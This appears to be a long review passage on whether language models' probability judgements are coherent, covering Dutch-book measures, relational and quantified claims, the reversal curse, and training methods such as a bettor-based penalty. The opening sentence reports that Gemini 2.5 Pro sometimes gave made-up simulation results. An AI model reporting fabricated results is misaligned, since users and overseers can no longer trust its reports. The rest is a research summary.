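Reasoning alone wasn't enough for problems that needed a numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and it sometimes reported made-up results. Once it could execute Python code, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the ideal.

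Filbry and colleagues also tested coherence in updating with the game of Twenty Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal. They used Bayes' theorem to combine the model's own judgements of how well each answer fitted each animal, and compared the result with the model's overall credences, since they had no external source of correct probabilities. Reasoning brought the two closer together for all three models they tested with it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* provides some evidence that model size matters too. Among models from five families that had no training beyond text prediction, the larger and more capable ones had credences that fitted the theorem better.

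These findings are compatible with Potash's, because Filbry and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while all of Potash's models reasoned and differed only in how much. A calculation that takes several steps may require some reasoning, but further tokens may add nothing once the model has finished it. Filbry and colleagues noticed that their models often used thousands of tokens to recheck an answer that was already correct.

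The information in the prompt probably also matters. If it contains every number needed, careful reasoning leads each session to the correct answer, and correct answers are coherent with each other. If the model has to decide what "usually" means, each session can choose a different number and reason correctly from it. More reasoning within a session can't make its number match the others. Potash's residuals fit this explanation, since most were close to zero on fully specified simple problems and larger on verbal ones. DeepSeek was an exception, with larger persistent errors on the fully specified questions. Potash didn't run a direct test, which would put the same questions to one model with its reasoning switched on and off.

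Older results also suggest that reasoning in separate sessions does little to improve coherence on uncertain claims about the world. When Freedman and Toni asked models to think step by step, the share of GPT-4o's pairs that missed by more than 0.1 fell only from 59% to 56%. But GPT-4o wasn't trained to reason at length, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

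The studies use different measures, but some results can be converted. For a claim and its negation, the guaranteed profit is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities, because the smallest correction splits that difference equally between them. Li and colleagues' results therefore correspond to average profits of about 0.03 for Jev, 0.15 for Qwen's token probabilities and 0.06 for its stated probabilities. GPT-OSS-120B's profit was only 0.002, even though its answers about 14 events had to satisfy many more conditions.

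These results do not establish that GPT-OSS-120B is the most coherent of these systems. The share price prompt contained 60 numbers from which any session could estimate the same frequencies, whereas a pair of ambiguous sentences provides no comparable data. Andrews and Sarkar also warn that their ranking of models might change with a different subject or prompt.

The scores also depend on how extreme answers are treated. Credences of 0.01 in a claim and 0.97 in its negation sum to 0.02 less than 1, as do credences of 0.50 and 0.48. But in the first pair, the answer about the negation implies a probability of 0.03 for the claim, three times the direct answer, which is a large difference if the claim is about a rare danger. Log-odds reflect this difference, but they are infinite at 0 and 1, so a tester who uses them has to clip the answers, replacing any beyond a chosen limit with the limit.

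Potash clipped answers at 0.01 and 0.99. If a model's direct answer is 0 and its other answers imply 0.05, the residual has a size of 1.65, but it would be 3.96 with a limit of 0.001. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave more answers of exactly 0 or 1 than any other model, and changing the limit to 0.001 raises its mean residual from 0.26 to 0.37. The order of the models is otherwise stable, so the choice of limit matters mainly for Gemini's score.

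On the ordinary probability scale, a model can look coherent simply because it answers near 0 or 1. Seventy percent of Qwen's stated probabilities were either 0.05 or 0.95. Whenever it gave 0.05 to a claim and 0.95 to its negation, the pair was perfectly coherent, however uncertain the evidence. Most of its pairs were exactly coherent, but the rest included some where it gave a high probability to both claims. This explains why its stated answers missed by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's but had a larger average miss.

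Jev's coherence also depended on its confidence. Its average miss was 0.142 when its answer to the positive claim was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when the answer was at least 0.4 away from it. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on only the 253 pairs where Jev and Qwen's token probabilities gave nearly the same answer to the positive claim. The average miss was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen, so a difference in confidence doesn't explain the gap.

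Most models would score well on a test made up of questions with obvious answers, and the results would reveal very little about their coherence. Potash dealt with this problem when choosing the questions, by keeping only those where the correct probabilities of the claim and of the hidden states lay between 0.1 and 0.9. Andrews and Sarkar's ranges have a similar effect, because a return more than one standard deviation below zero is unusual but far from impossible.

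## Experiments on relations and quantifiers

A direct test of a model's credences about "all" would start from a list of names, such as five students who sat an exam. In separate sessions, the tester asks how likely it is that each individual student passed, that everyone passed in each of the 26 groups of two or more, and that "every student on the list passed". The last question rewords the one about the group of five. This gives 32 credences to compare with 32 possible worlds, and the linear program described earlier then finds the guaranteed profit.

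The conjunctions matter because together they determine the probability of every world. With three students, for example:

P(nobody passed) = 1 − [P(Ana) + P(Ben) + P(Carla)] + [P(Ana and Ben) + P(Ana and Carla) + P(Ben and Carla)] − P(all three)

Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to each of three students passing, 0.1 to each pair passing and 0.05 to all three passing. The credences about any two students are coherent, and 0.05 is within the limits that the three single credences set for "all three passed". But the inclusion–exclusion formula gives −0.25 for "nobody passed", so the whole set is incoherent. A test that compared the universal claim only with its instances would miss this.

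No one seems to have published a full version of this test on a language model, though the literature is growing fast and may already contain one. Dragonevskiy's definition of understanding covers bets on a quantified claim and its instances, but the accompanying experiments include no such bets. Existing studies provide only partial evidence. Some measure credences in relational claims without quantifiers, and others use quantifiers but record only "yes" or "no".

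### Five relations in four small models

Dragonevskiy measured credences separately for each relation in four models with public weights: Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and SmolLM3 (3 billion). The credences came from the probabilities of the first token of each answer. The questions formed 600 groups of linked claims, some about invented people and things and some about real capitals, mountains and rivers. The table gives the median guaranteed profit per unit staked.

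| Relation | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the capital of | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Is higher than | 0.249 | 0.000 | 0.428 | 0.115 |
| Is longer than | 0.081 | 0.000 | 0.482 | 0.038 |
| Is older than | 0.075 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.062 |
| A ball is in a box | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.045 |

Each of these bets compares a claim either with its negation or with the same claim in another question format, so the bets don't test transitivity and the profit cannot exceed 0.5. A median of 0.482 is therefore close to the worst possible score. It corresponds to a gap of 0.96, as when a model gives "this river is longer than that one" a probability of 0.98 in one format and 0.02 in the other. The same model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals and ages.

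Dragonevskiy's explanation is that the 7B model is inconsistent about facts it hasn't learned reliably. That is plausible for rivers, but the preprint doesn't separately measure which facts the model has learned. The age questions were probably about invented people. If so, the model couldn't have learned those answers either, yet it answered consistently.

Dragonevskiy had planned the figures for each relation in advance, as a by-product of the study. The main result was the median profit over all the main types of question. Dragonevskiy had planned to abandon the project if this was below 0.05 for every model, and it was 0.024 for the smallest Qwen model, 0.019 for SmolLM3 and almost zero for the other two. Dragonevskiy accepts that incoherence within a single format is negligible by this measure, and says that the interpretation that follows was made after seeing the results.

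The low medians are partly an artefact of pooling. A model that answers "yes" to everything with full confidence passes every check on paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity, and fails only on negation. Since most of the checks did not test negation, the pooled median can be near zero even for a model whose answers don't depend on the questions. Dragonevskiy later found that the 7B model's credences were close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, and concedes that some of its apparent coherence comes only from this confidence. The 1.5B model's credences were more moderate, so its low mean profit on transitivity, 0.004 before further training, is more likely to reflect real coherence.

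Three faults in the readout came to light during the work:

- In one Russian format, a letter that labelled an answer option matched the first token of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the meaning of answers, and Dragonevskiy discarded the whole first run.
- A template that switched on a model's reasoning mode used up the token that should have held the answer.
- In a format with numbered options, the answers barely correlated with those in the other formats, and an irrelevant opening remark could reverse them.

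A filter was meant to catch such problems by dropping cases where the expected answers had less than half the probability, but it missed all three. The bets between formats exposed them, which supports asking the same thing in several ways. It also shows that a large profit may come from a broken readout.

The two remaining formats were a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English. A model might have learned a lot about a mountain under its English name but little under its Russian one, and the table can't separate this from difficulty with "higher than". Dragonevskiy is the preprint's only author and says that no outside expert has reviewed it. The thresholds were in dated files in the project's own directory, not in a public registry. The models are also small and, by late 2026, old. The figures suggest that coherence can vary a great deal between relations inside one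 model, but they are weak evidence about which relations current systems handle poorly.

### Comparisons that contradict each other

A model can compare two mountains or two rivers without using a figure for either, so its comparisons may be inconsistent with its figures. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) compared models' numerical answers, such as the length of a river or the height of a building, with the same models' choices of which of two was greater. The material included about a thousand each of rivers, buildings and cities. The choices often contradicted the models' own numbers.

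A model that relied only on its numbers could never rank river A above B, B above C, and C above A, because numbers put the rivers in a consistent order. But these models relied partly on simpler cues, and were biased by an entity's position in the question, its popularity, and the words that tend to occur near it in text. Letting a model reason in writing before answering made it use the numbers more consistently.

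The study recorded choices rather than credences, but a bias towards one position would make credences incoherent too. Suppose a model has no information about the lengths of two rivers and gives a probability of 0.6 that the first one named is longer. It would then give "the Arda is longer than the Brent" a probability of 0.6 when the question names the Arda first and 0.4 when it names the Brent first. A bettor could buy a bet on that claim from the model at the lower price and sell it back at the higher one, making a profit whichever river is longer.

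*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) looked for circles directly. One of its tasks asks a model to compare people's birth dates, two at a time. Each answer becomes an arrow from one person to another, and the score is the smallest share of arrows the tester must delete to remove every circle. If a model makes six comparisons among four people, and deleting one arrow removes every circle, the score is 1/6. Calculating this score for large groups requires solving the NP-hard ordering problem described earlier. If the tester supplies the true order, the score becomes the share of wrong answers, which measures accuracy instead.

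Counting circles of three is much easier, because the number of comparisons that each item wins is enough. In any three items that are in order, exactly one beats the other two. So with n items, where item i wins wᵢ comparisons and there are no ties:

circles of three = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σᵢ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

Five items with 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins contain 10 − (6 + 1 + 1) = 2 circles.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) is about choices of this kind in which a model judges which of two items deserves priority. It cites evidence that models' preferences often form circles, especially when the items are close in quality. There may be no fact for a credence to be about when the model is expressing a preference. Even for factual comparisons, a circle of yes/no answers is weakest as evidence of a conflict when the items are close. By the triple inequality, the credences around the circle are incoherent if they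 average 0.7, but can be coherent if they average 0.6. Yes/no answers don't distinguish these cases, so a test for real conflict has to ask for the credences.

### Inverse relations and the reversal curse

"Ana is Ben's mother" and "Ben is Ana's child" are true in exactly the same worlds, so they should get the same credence. The best-known evidence that models treat such pairs differently is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) repeats the standard example, in which a model that has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer often can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

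*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the usual summary of the reversal curse, that a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", can mislead because swapping two names doesn't always produce a valid inference. For example, "Ana is Ben's mother" doesn't imply "Ben is Ana's mother". A fair test needs the right inverse relation, and a model that swapped the names regardless of the relation would make a different mistake.

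In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail to reverse relations because they haven't learned what the relations mean or because they produce text from left to right. The researchers trained small models from scratch on invented families to control what the models knew. For some families, the training text stated every relation in both directions, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For 500 other families, it gave only one direction.

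With 2,000 fully described families, the best models answered more than 95% of questions about the missing directions correctly. The models then had to complete texts about new people, introduced only in the prompt, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of". With 2,000 families they got almost none right, but accuracy rose steeply with more families and eventually passed 95%. With 10,000 families, accuracy on inverse relations also rose from 13.5% to 95% when each family had ten versions of its paragraph instead of one.

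So the models could learn the rule, but their performance still depended on the order of the names. A model that has read "A is the father of B" can answer "Who is the son of A?", because the question names A and the answer is B, as in the training text. Performance dropped substantially when the question named B and the answer was A. A diffusion model, which doesn't generate text from left to right, had no such drop. Zhu and colleagues conclude that most reversal failures come from the order of generation. Their evidence is strong for small models trained on clean synthetic data about families, but extending the conclusion to large commercial models is an extrapolation.

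*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still lists the reversal curse as a fundamental failure and observes that the remedies all expose models to both directions of a relation. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the limit is not inherent. By changing the training data, they raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversals from almost zero to 50%.

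A model that answers questions about a relation correctly in both directions may still store each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. These models could answer reversed questions only if training had made them predict the name in question. The researchers found little sign of a single representation of the fact inside the networks, and the two directions looked like distinct entries. If so, the entries need not agree, and correcting one might leave the other unchanged.

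These experiments score whether a model produces the right name, not its credence in a claim. Suppose a model gives "Dora" a probability of 0.95 when asked for Ben's mother, but gives "Ben" only 0.01 when asked for Dora's son. If both figures were credences in the same claim, they would allow a guaranteed profit of 0.47. But Dora may have several sons, and the probabilities of the possible next tokens must add up to 1, so the second figure isn't a fair measure of the model's credence that Ben is her son. A better test is to ask the model "Is Dora Ben's mother?" and "Is Ben Dora's son?". Both questions contain both names, so the model only has to recognise the connection, and even a model with a severe reversal curse can pass.

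### Facts joined by "and", "or" and "not"

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Ana, lives in, Leeds). In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) built three sets of claims from such graphs. Some claims were single facts and others joined facts with "and" or "or". They gave models relevant facts from the graph and asked whether each claim was true, and the models answered only yes or no.

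The consistency measure compares the answer to a combined claim with the answers to its parts. A model should accept "p and q" if and only if it accepts both p and q, and should accept "p or q" if and only if it accepts at least one. The models often broke these rules, especially on complex claims.

A model with coherent credences can still break the rules. Suppose it answers "yes" whenever its credence is above 0.5. If it has a credence of 0.6 in each of two independent claims, its credence in their conjunction is 0.36, so it accepts each claim but rejects the conjunction, which counts as inconsistent. If its credence in each is 0.4, its credence in "p or q" is 0.64, so it rejects each claim but accepts the disjunction, which is also inconsistent. This objection is weaker here than elsewhere, because a model given the relevant facts has little reason to be unsure.

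The negation test is harder to defend. Ghosh and colleagues negated a simple fact by replacing its object with a false one, so "Ana lives in Leeds" might become "Ana lives in York". These claims are not opposites, because both are false if Ana lives in Hull. A model with no information about where she lives can reasonably reject both. Some relations also allow several true objects. If Ana speaks both French and Spanish, a model can accept a claim about each language without contradiction.

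*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests numerical credences on two-hop questions, where the answer to one question is needed for the next, such as where the director of a film was born. Each credence is the model's probability that its own answer is correct. The paper maintains that these credences must obey the rules of probability even when the questions are asked in different conversations.

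If a model is 90% sure who directed the film and 80% sure where that person was born, the birthplace it gives for the director must have a probability of at least 0.7, because the doubts of 0.1 and 0.2 add up to at most 0.3. The probability can be above 0.8, because even if the model has the wrong director, the right one could have been born in the same city. The usual upper limit for a conjunction, here 0.8, applies only if the question asks about both steps.

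### "Some", "all" and the members of a category

Ghosh and colleagues also included 500 "there exists" claims, each paired with its negation in "for all" form. For example, "some student passed" is paired with "every student failed to pass", and exactly one of the two is true. Consistency on these pairs was 0.78 for GPT-4o and between 0.00 and 0.13 for the smaller models.

A model that answered at random would give opposite answers to half the pairs and score about 0.5. A score near zero means that the model gives the same answer to both claims almost every time. This looks more like a habit of agreeing, or of refusing to agree, than a failure to reason about quantifiers. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) repeats an example without quantifiers from Ghosh and colleagues, in which Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, said that an albatross is an organism and also that it is not.

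The same survey describes a failure to pass a property from a category to its members. A model agreed that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, then answered "no" when asked whether a sparrow has feet. In terms of credences, the requirement is:

P(a sparrow has feet) ≥ P(all birds have feet) + P(a sparrow is a bird) − 1

If the credences on the right are 0.95 and 0.99, the credence on the left must be at least 0.94. The recorded answers were yes or no, so the example doesn't show how large the conflict is. The example also depends on reading "birds have feet" as a claim about all birds.

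Formal notation avoids that difficulty because every statement has a definite meaning and truth value. *On the logical skills of large language models* (2025) generates problems in first-order logic, including some about which sets belong to which, and counts correct answers as the number of variables and joined parts grows. The scores therefore measure accuracy but not coherence, and a model that got 80% right could be incoherent in many ways or in few.

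Li and colleagues came closest to measuring credences in "some". In their test with three labels, denying one label amounts to claiming that some label among the other two applies. Jev's credence in a single label averaged 0.38, so the sum for two labels averaged 0.76. Its credence that the remaining label did not apply should have averaged the same, but it averaged only about 0.67. Qwen's token probabilities for such claims were too low whether the question used "not" or named the two labels with "either … or", so the word "not" can't be the whole explanation.

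"Most" also places exact limits on credences once the domain is fixed. For five students, it means that at least three passed. If S is the sum of the credences that each student passed, the credence that most of them passed must lie between (S − 2)/3 and S/3, and between 0 and 1. The lower limit holds because at most two students pass when the claim is false and at most five when it is true. If the credence for each student is 0.9, S is 4.5 and the credence in "most" must be at least 0.83, although the credence in "all" can be as low as 0.5. If the credence for each is 0.4, the credence in "most" can be anywhere from 0 to 0.67.

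### Forecasts with a deadline

"The school will close by the end of 2030" is an existential claim about time, because it is true if the school closes on any date up to then. A closure that meets an earlier deadline also meets a later one, so a coherent credence can't fall as the deadline moves later.

Deadlines also allow a stricter test. A school can close for the first time in only one year, so the credences for the separate years must add up to the credence for the whole period:

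P(closes by the end of 2030) = P(first closes in 2027) + … + P(first closes in 2030), if it is open at the start of 2027

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.05 to the school closing in each of the four years and 0.12 to it closing by the deadline. A bettor sells the four yearly claims for a total of 0.20 and buys the deadline claim for 0.12. If the school closes by the deadline, the payouts cancel, and if it stays open, no claim pays out. The bettor keeps 0.08 either way, or 0.016 per unit staked.

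For events that can recur, such as floods, the words "for the first time" are essential. Without them, yearly credences of 0.05 are compatible with any credence from 0.05 to 0.20 in "at least one flood by the end of 2030".

Researchers have tested the general rule behind the weaker test. Filbry and colleagues checked whether forecasts give an event at least as much probability as any event it includes, and Li and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models' forecasts failed checks of this kind. The long-range share price forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected don't test the rule, because each concerned the return on one particular day. A return two years from now isn't part of a return five years from now, so neither forecast limits the other.

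### When the conflict may be in the wording

Every test in ordinary language depends on a translation into logic, and people don't use "all" and "some" the way logicians do. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* argues that the conclusions people normally draw from a statement differ systematically from those that follow logically. The paper discusses misleading claims that pass a logical check, but the same difference can make reasonable answers fail a coherence test.

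"Some students passed" usually suggests that some did not. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "all the students passed" and 0.35 to "some of the students passed". If "some" means "at least one", as it does in logic, these probabilities seriously conflict, because "all" implies "some" when there are any students. If the 0.35 is instead for "some but not all", the two claims exclude each other, and the probabilities are coherent because they add up to 0.95, which is less than 1.

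Generic statements are looser still, because they allow exceptions. "Birds fly" can be true even though penguins don't fly. A model can therefore coherently assign 0.97 to "birds fly", close to 1 to "penguins are birds" and 0.01 to "penguins fly". The inequality about sparrows, applied to penguins, would wrongly classify these probabilities as incoherent, because it assumes a claim without exceptions.

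The word "everyone" does not specify which people it covers. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev are in a class, and the prompt mentions that Dev may have been too ill to sit the exam. The model gives 0.7 to "everyone passed" and 0.5 to "Dev passed". These answers are incoherent if "everyone" means the whole class, but they may reflect a narrower reading, everyone who sat the exam, which might not include Dev.

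An explicit list can show whether the conflict comes from how the model interprets the questions. The tester can ask, "Consider Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev. How likely is it that all four of them passed? Anyone who did not sit the exam counts as not having passed." The tester adds the same final sentence to the question about Dev. If the answer about all four drops to 0.45, the earlier conflict was probably a difference in interpretation. If the model still answers 0.7 for all four and 0.5 for Dev, the conflict is real. A bettor who sells a bet on all four and buys one on Dev at those prices is guaranteed a profit of at least 0.2 if each bet pays 1. The tester can clarify "some" in the same way, by writing "at least one of these four, and possibly all of them".

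Ambiguity doesn't excuse every inconsistency, however. It can't explain why a model contradicts itself about which of two named rivers is longer. And a model that interprets "everyone" differently from one session to the next will mislead its users even if each answer is sensible, because they can't tell which interpretation the model used.

People tend to judge an event more probable when a description names its parts, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. A model that showed the same effect would give a higher probability to "someone passed" when the question named the four students. Li and colleagues tested for the effect by comparing "not this label" with a question that named the other two labels, and found it in neither Jev nor Qwen.

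## Training and correcting models for coherence

Ordinary training never compares a language model's answers to related questions, so it doesn't make the model's credences coherent. Some researchers have added this comparison to training, and others have corrected the answers afterwards. Both approaches can remove most of the incoherence they target. But the resulting credences may be uninformative or confidently wrong, and no published experiment seems to have tried either approach on claims that use "all" or "some".

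### Why predicting text is not enough

The earlier example of two camps of writers illustrates a theorem that Dragonevskiy proves about perfect predictors of text. Suppose two authors write equally often about an exam. The first always says that Ana passed, and writes formally 60% of the time. The second always says that she failed, and writes formally 40% of the time. When a question is formal, the best prediction of the answer depends on which author is likely to be writing:

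P(first author | formal) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

The model's credence that Ana passed is therefore 0.6 when the question is formal and, by the same calculation, 0.4 when it is casual. A bettor can buy the claim at 0.4 and sell it at 0.6. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 0.2, or 0.1 per unit staked, whether or not Ana passed. Longer prompts can widen the gap. With five independent signs of style, each as informative as this one, the credences would be about 0.88 and 0.12.

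Style is evidence about the author, so the model has predicted the text correctly. Dragonevskiy replies that a user's style is not evidence about Ana's result.

The reply holds only when the wording carries no evidence. "Why did Ana fail?" presupposes that she failed, so a model may reasonably lower its credence that she passed. Dragonevskiy therefore requires equal credences only across wordings that the people deploying the model have declared equivalent. The theorem is also about perfect text prediction, so it gives no estimate of the gap in a chat model that has had further training.

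Incoherence can arise even if everyone writes in the same style, because authors don't write about most things. Suppose one author writes only that Ana is older than Ben, another only that Ben is older than Carla, and a third only that Carla is older than Ana. Each author is consistent, but a model that has learned this text exactly gives all three claims a credence of 1. Averaging the credences of coherent authors is sure to give a coherent result only if the average for every claim includes every author.

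Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, studied this kind of learning in small models. They simulated groups of authors, each with a consistent ordering of some of 200 items, and trained models from scratch on the authors' texts. For claims on which most authors had expressed a view, a model's credence was close to the share of those authors who agreed. Some models violated as many as one in five of the transitivity constraints tested. Models tended to violate more constraints when the authors' vote shares also violated more (a correlation of 0.54).

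### Training a model on its own conclusions

Betz and Richardson had each model write out the consequences of its own credences, then trained it on the result. At each step, they prompted the model with claims it gave high credence and let it continue the text. They kept the continuations the model scored as most probable, hid the word for the relation in each sentence, and trained the model to fill it in. In one group of models, this reduced transitivity violations from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the original texts produced no comparable improvement.

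In models that started out overconfident, the credences became much less extreme at first, but then gradually moved away from 0.5 again. So the models didn't become coherent just by moving every credence towards 0.5. They may still have been falsely certain, because the simulated authors disagreed about orderings that had no correct answer.

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, tested more of the rules of probability. Self-training made the model's credences depend less on the order in which the prompt listed the evidence, and made them follow the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities more closely. Before self-training, the credences for a claim and its negation already added up to about 1.

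Their transitivity test is stricter than coherence. It requires the credence that Ana is older than Carla to be at least the product of the credences that Ana is older than Ben and that Ben is older than Carla. In the earlier example of three equally likely orders, those two credences are each 2/3, so their product is 4/9, but the credence that Ana is older than Carla is 1/3. These credences fail the test even though they come from a probability distribution, so some of the recorded violations may not have been incoherent.

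In the 2023 experiments, Betz and Richardson also taught models a statement that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that continued self-training accepted the statement and stayed about as coherent as before. When models instead trained on the statement together with a record of their earlier beliefs, their credences became almost uninformative, and the transitivity measures became more than four times worse.

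The artificial language could express only comparisons between two named items. It had no quantifiers, or even the connectives "and" and "or", and Betz and Richardson left first-order logic to future work.

### Penalties for breaking logical rules

Another approach adds a penalty for breaking a known rule. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced a widely used one. It treats the claims as independent events with the model's credences as their probabilities, and calculates how likely they are to satisfy the rule:

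semantic loss = −ln P(the rule holds)

This loss rewards certainty as well as coherence. Suppose the rule is that exactly one of "Ana passed" and "Ana failed" is true. The probability that the rule holds is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, where p and q are the credences in the two statements.

| Ana passed | Ana failed | Coherent? | P(the rule holds) | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.69 |
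| 0.7 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | No | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 0 |

The incoherent pair in the third row has a lower loss than either of the moderate coherent pairs. The loss is zero only when the model is certain, and it is the same whichever answer is true. Training on this loss therefore requires something else to keep the answers accurate, and even then it discourages warranted uncertainty.

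In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a question-answering model with the semantic loss. On entities absent from the training data, the fine-tuned model was more accurate and more consistent than both the original model and ConCoRD, which corrects a model's answers after it gives them. When only 5 to 10% of the facts were available for training, it also did better on facts that followed from those facts than a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

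Accuracy improved along with consistency, so the model hadn't just become certain of falsehoods. But the semantic loss uses propositional logic, so a rule such as "all birds are animals" must be written as a separate implication for each bird. The model can learn to satisfy every instance without learning a coherent probability for the general claim.

### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy's preprint sets the training penalty to the profit a bettor can guarantee by betting against the model's credences. For credences p and q, the penalty is |p + q − 1|/2 for a claim and its negation, and |p − q|/2 for one claim in two question formats. Training lowers the credences at which the bettor sells and raises those at which the bettor buys. Unlike the semantic loss, this penalty is zero for every coherent pair, such as 0.7 for a claim and 0.3 for its negation.

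The first experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the four models that Dragonevskiy had measured. A control version was trained only to answer yes/no questions about real facts. The other version was trained on the same questions with the profit penalty added. Over four runs, the penalty reduced the median profit on negation pairs from 0.237 to 0.003, but half the runs collapsed. In these runs, the model did no better than chance on questions that required chaining comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, one in which every credence was 0.5 and another in which the credences were extreme and agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

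A second experiment added a term that rewards accuracy:

loss = task loss + 0.3 × bettor's profit + 0.5 × (p − t)²

where t is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The last term covered claims whose truth was known and their negations, but not claims about invented people and things. Dragonevskiy made ten runs with this loss and ten with the task loss alone. In each run, the version kept was the one with the best combined score for accuracy and coherence on a separate set of questions.

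| Measure | Before training | Task loss only | With profit and accuracy terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit, claim and negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit, two question formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Mean profit, transitivity | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73% | 94% | 91% |

Learning facts alone made the model much more accurate but no more coherent. With both extra terms, the model was about as accurate as the control and far more coherent about negation. The conflict between formats was harder to remove, and the remaining mean profit of 0.041 corresponds to an average difference of about 0.08 between two answers to the same question. Of the ten runs, Dragonevskiy counted eight as stable, one as a real failure, and one as having narrowly missed the required accuracy on chains.

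Transitivity improved even though the bettor never bet on it during training. This happened in all ten runs, although Dragonevskiy had predicted that training on pairs would not improve checks on triples. The improvement was small because the profit started at only 0.0036. The larger effect was to prevent the damage that learning facts alone caused. Moderate answers also pass the transitivity check easily, since three credences of 0.5 total 1.5, well within the limits of 1 and 2. In the first experiment, the penalty left conjunctions almost unchanged, at 0.069 compared with 0.070 before training.

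Dragonevskiy later removed the bettor and kept the accuracy term, to find out which was responsible for the improvement. The mean profit between formats was then 0.137, no better than the control, so the improvement on that measure depends on the bettor. On negation, the accuracy term alone reduced the median profit to 0.118, and the bettor accounted for the rest of the reduction. The accuracy term's effect on negation is unsurprising, because a model that learns the truth value of both a claim and its negation also learns to make their probabilities add up to 1.

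Some of the effect depended on the exact wording used in training. In a replication with another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the median profit on negation was almost zero for the trained phrase, "it is not the case that". For a new phrase, "it is false that", it was 0.0052, still well below the control's 0.126 for the same phrase.

These experiments gave the bettor a list of which claims were logically linked. Ordinary text has no such list, so Dragonevskiy also tried a small network that had to learn where to bet. Half the available bets were decoys that paired a claim with the negation of an unrelated one, and these could never guarantee a profit. The network learned to put 75% of its stakes on genuine conflicts, up from about half, and the language model became roughly as coherent as it had against the exact bettor. But its average accuracy on chains of comparisons was only 74%.

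The method was less reliable at 7 billion parameters. The bettor's profit fell from 0.118 to zero on negation pairs and from 0.059 to 0.030 between formats, but one of four runs dropped to 51% accuracy on facts and another narrowly failed the stability test. Dragonevskiy then halved the weight on the bettor's profit in two runs and raised the weight on accuracy to 0.8 in two others. All four were stable, but two runs per setting are too few to show that the problem is solved.

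False certainty is also a concern with the larger model, which gave credences near 0 or 1 for almost all claims before this training. The stable runs after the change of settings were right about 76 to 80% of the time on new facts. A model that is right 80% of the time and always certain has an average squared error of 0.20 per claim. If it gave the same answers with credences of 0.8 and 0.2, the error would be 0.16. The bettor would make no profit on negation pairs in either case, so we can't tell from that profit which kind of model the training has produced.

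### Rewarding whole sets of answers

The bettor in these experiments compared two answers at a time. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the full linear program, so that the penalty covers every constraint that probability theory places on a set of answers. This needs no human ratings or known outcomes, because a computer program can generate the events and their logical relations. A second model could also look for questions that are likely to be difficult, based on earlier penalties.

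Andrews recommends asking about each event in several wordings, counting any disagreement between the answers as a violation, and giving the model one fixed role for each set of questions, since it isn't clear that an answer given as a weather forecaster should agree with one given in another role. He presents no training experiments, and stresses that a penalty for violations can only supplement other training because the coherent probabilities it produces could be arbitrary.

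The linear program is harder to use with probabilities that a model writes out than with token probabilities. Token probabilities change smoothly with the network's weights, so training can use the gradient of the penalty. A written number is a sample, so training generally has to use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers. Andrews and Sarkar suggest scoring a whole set of answers with the linear program. They are optimistic because GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when given all the questions together. Training might therefore teach a model to consider related events before it answers a question about one of them, but they haven't tested this.

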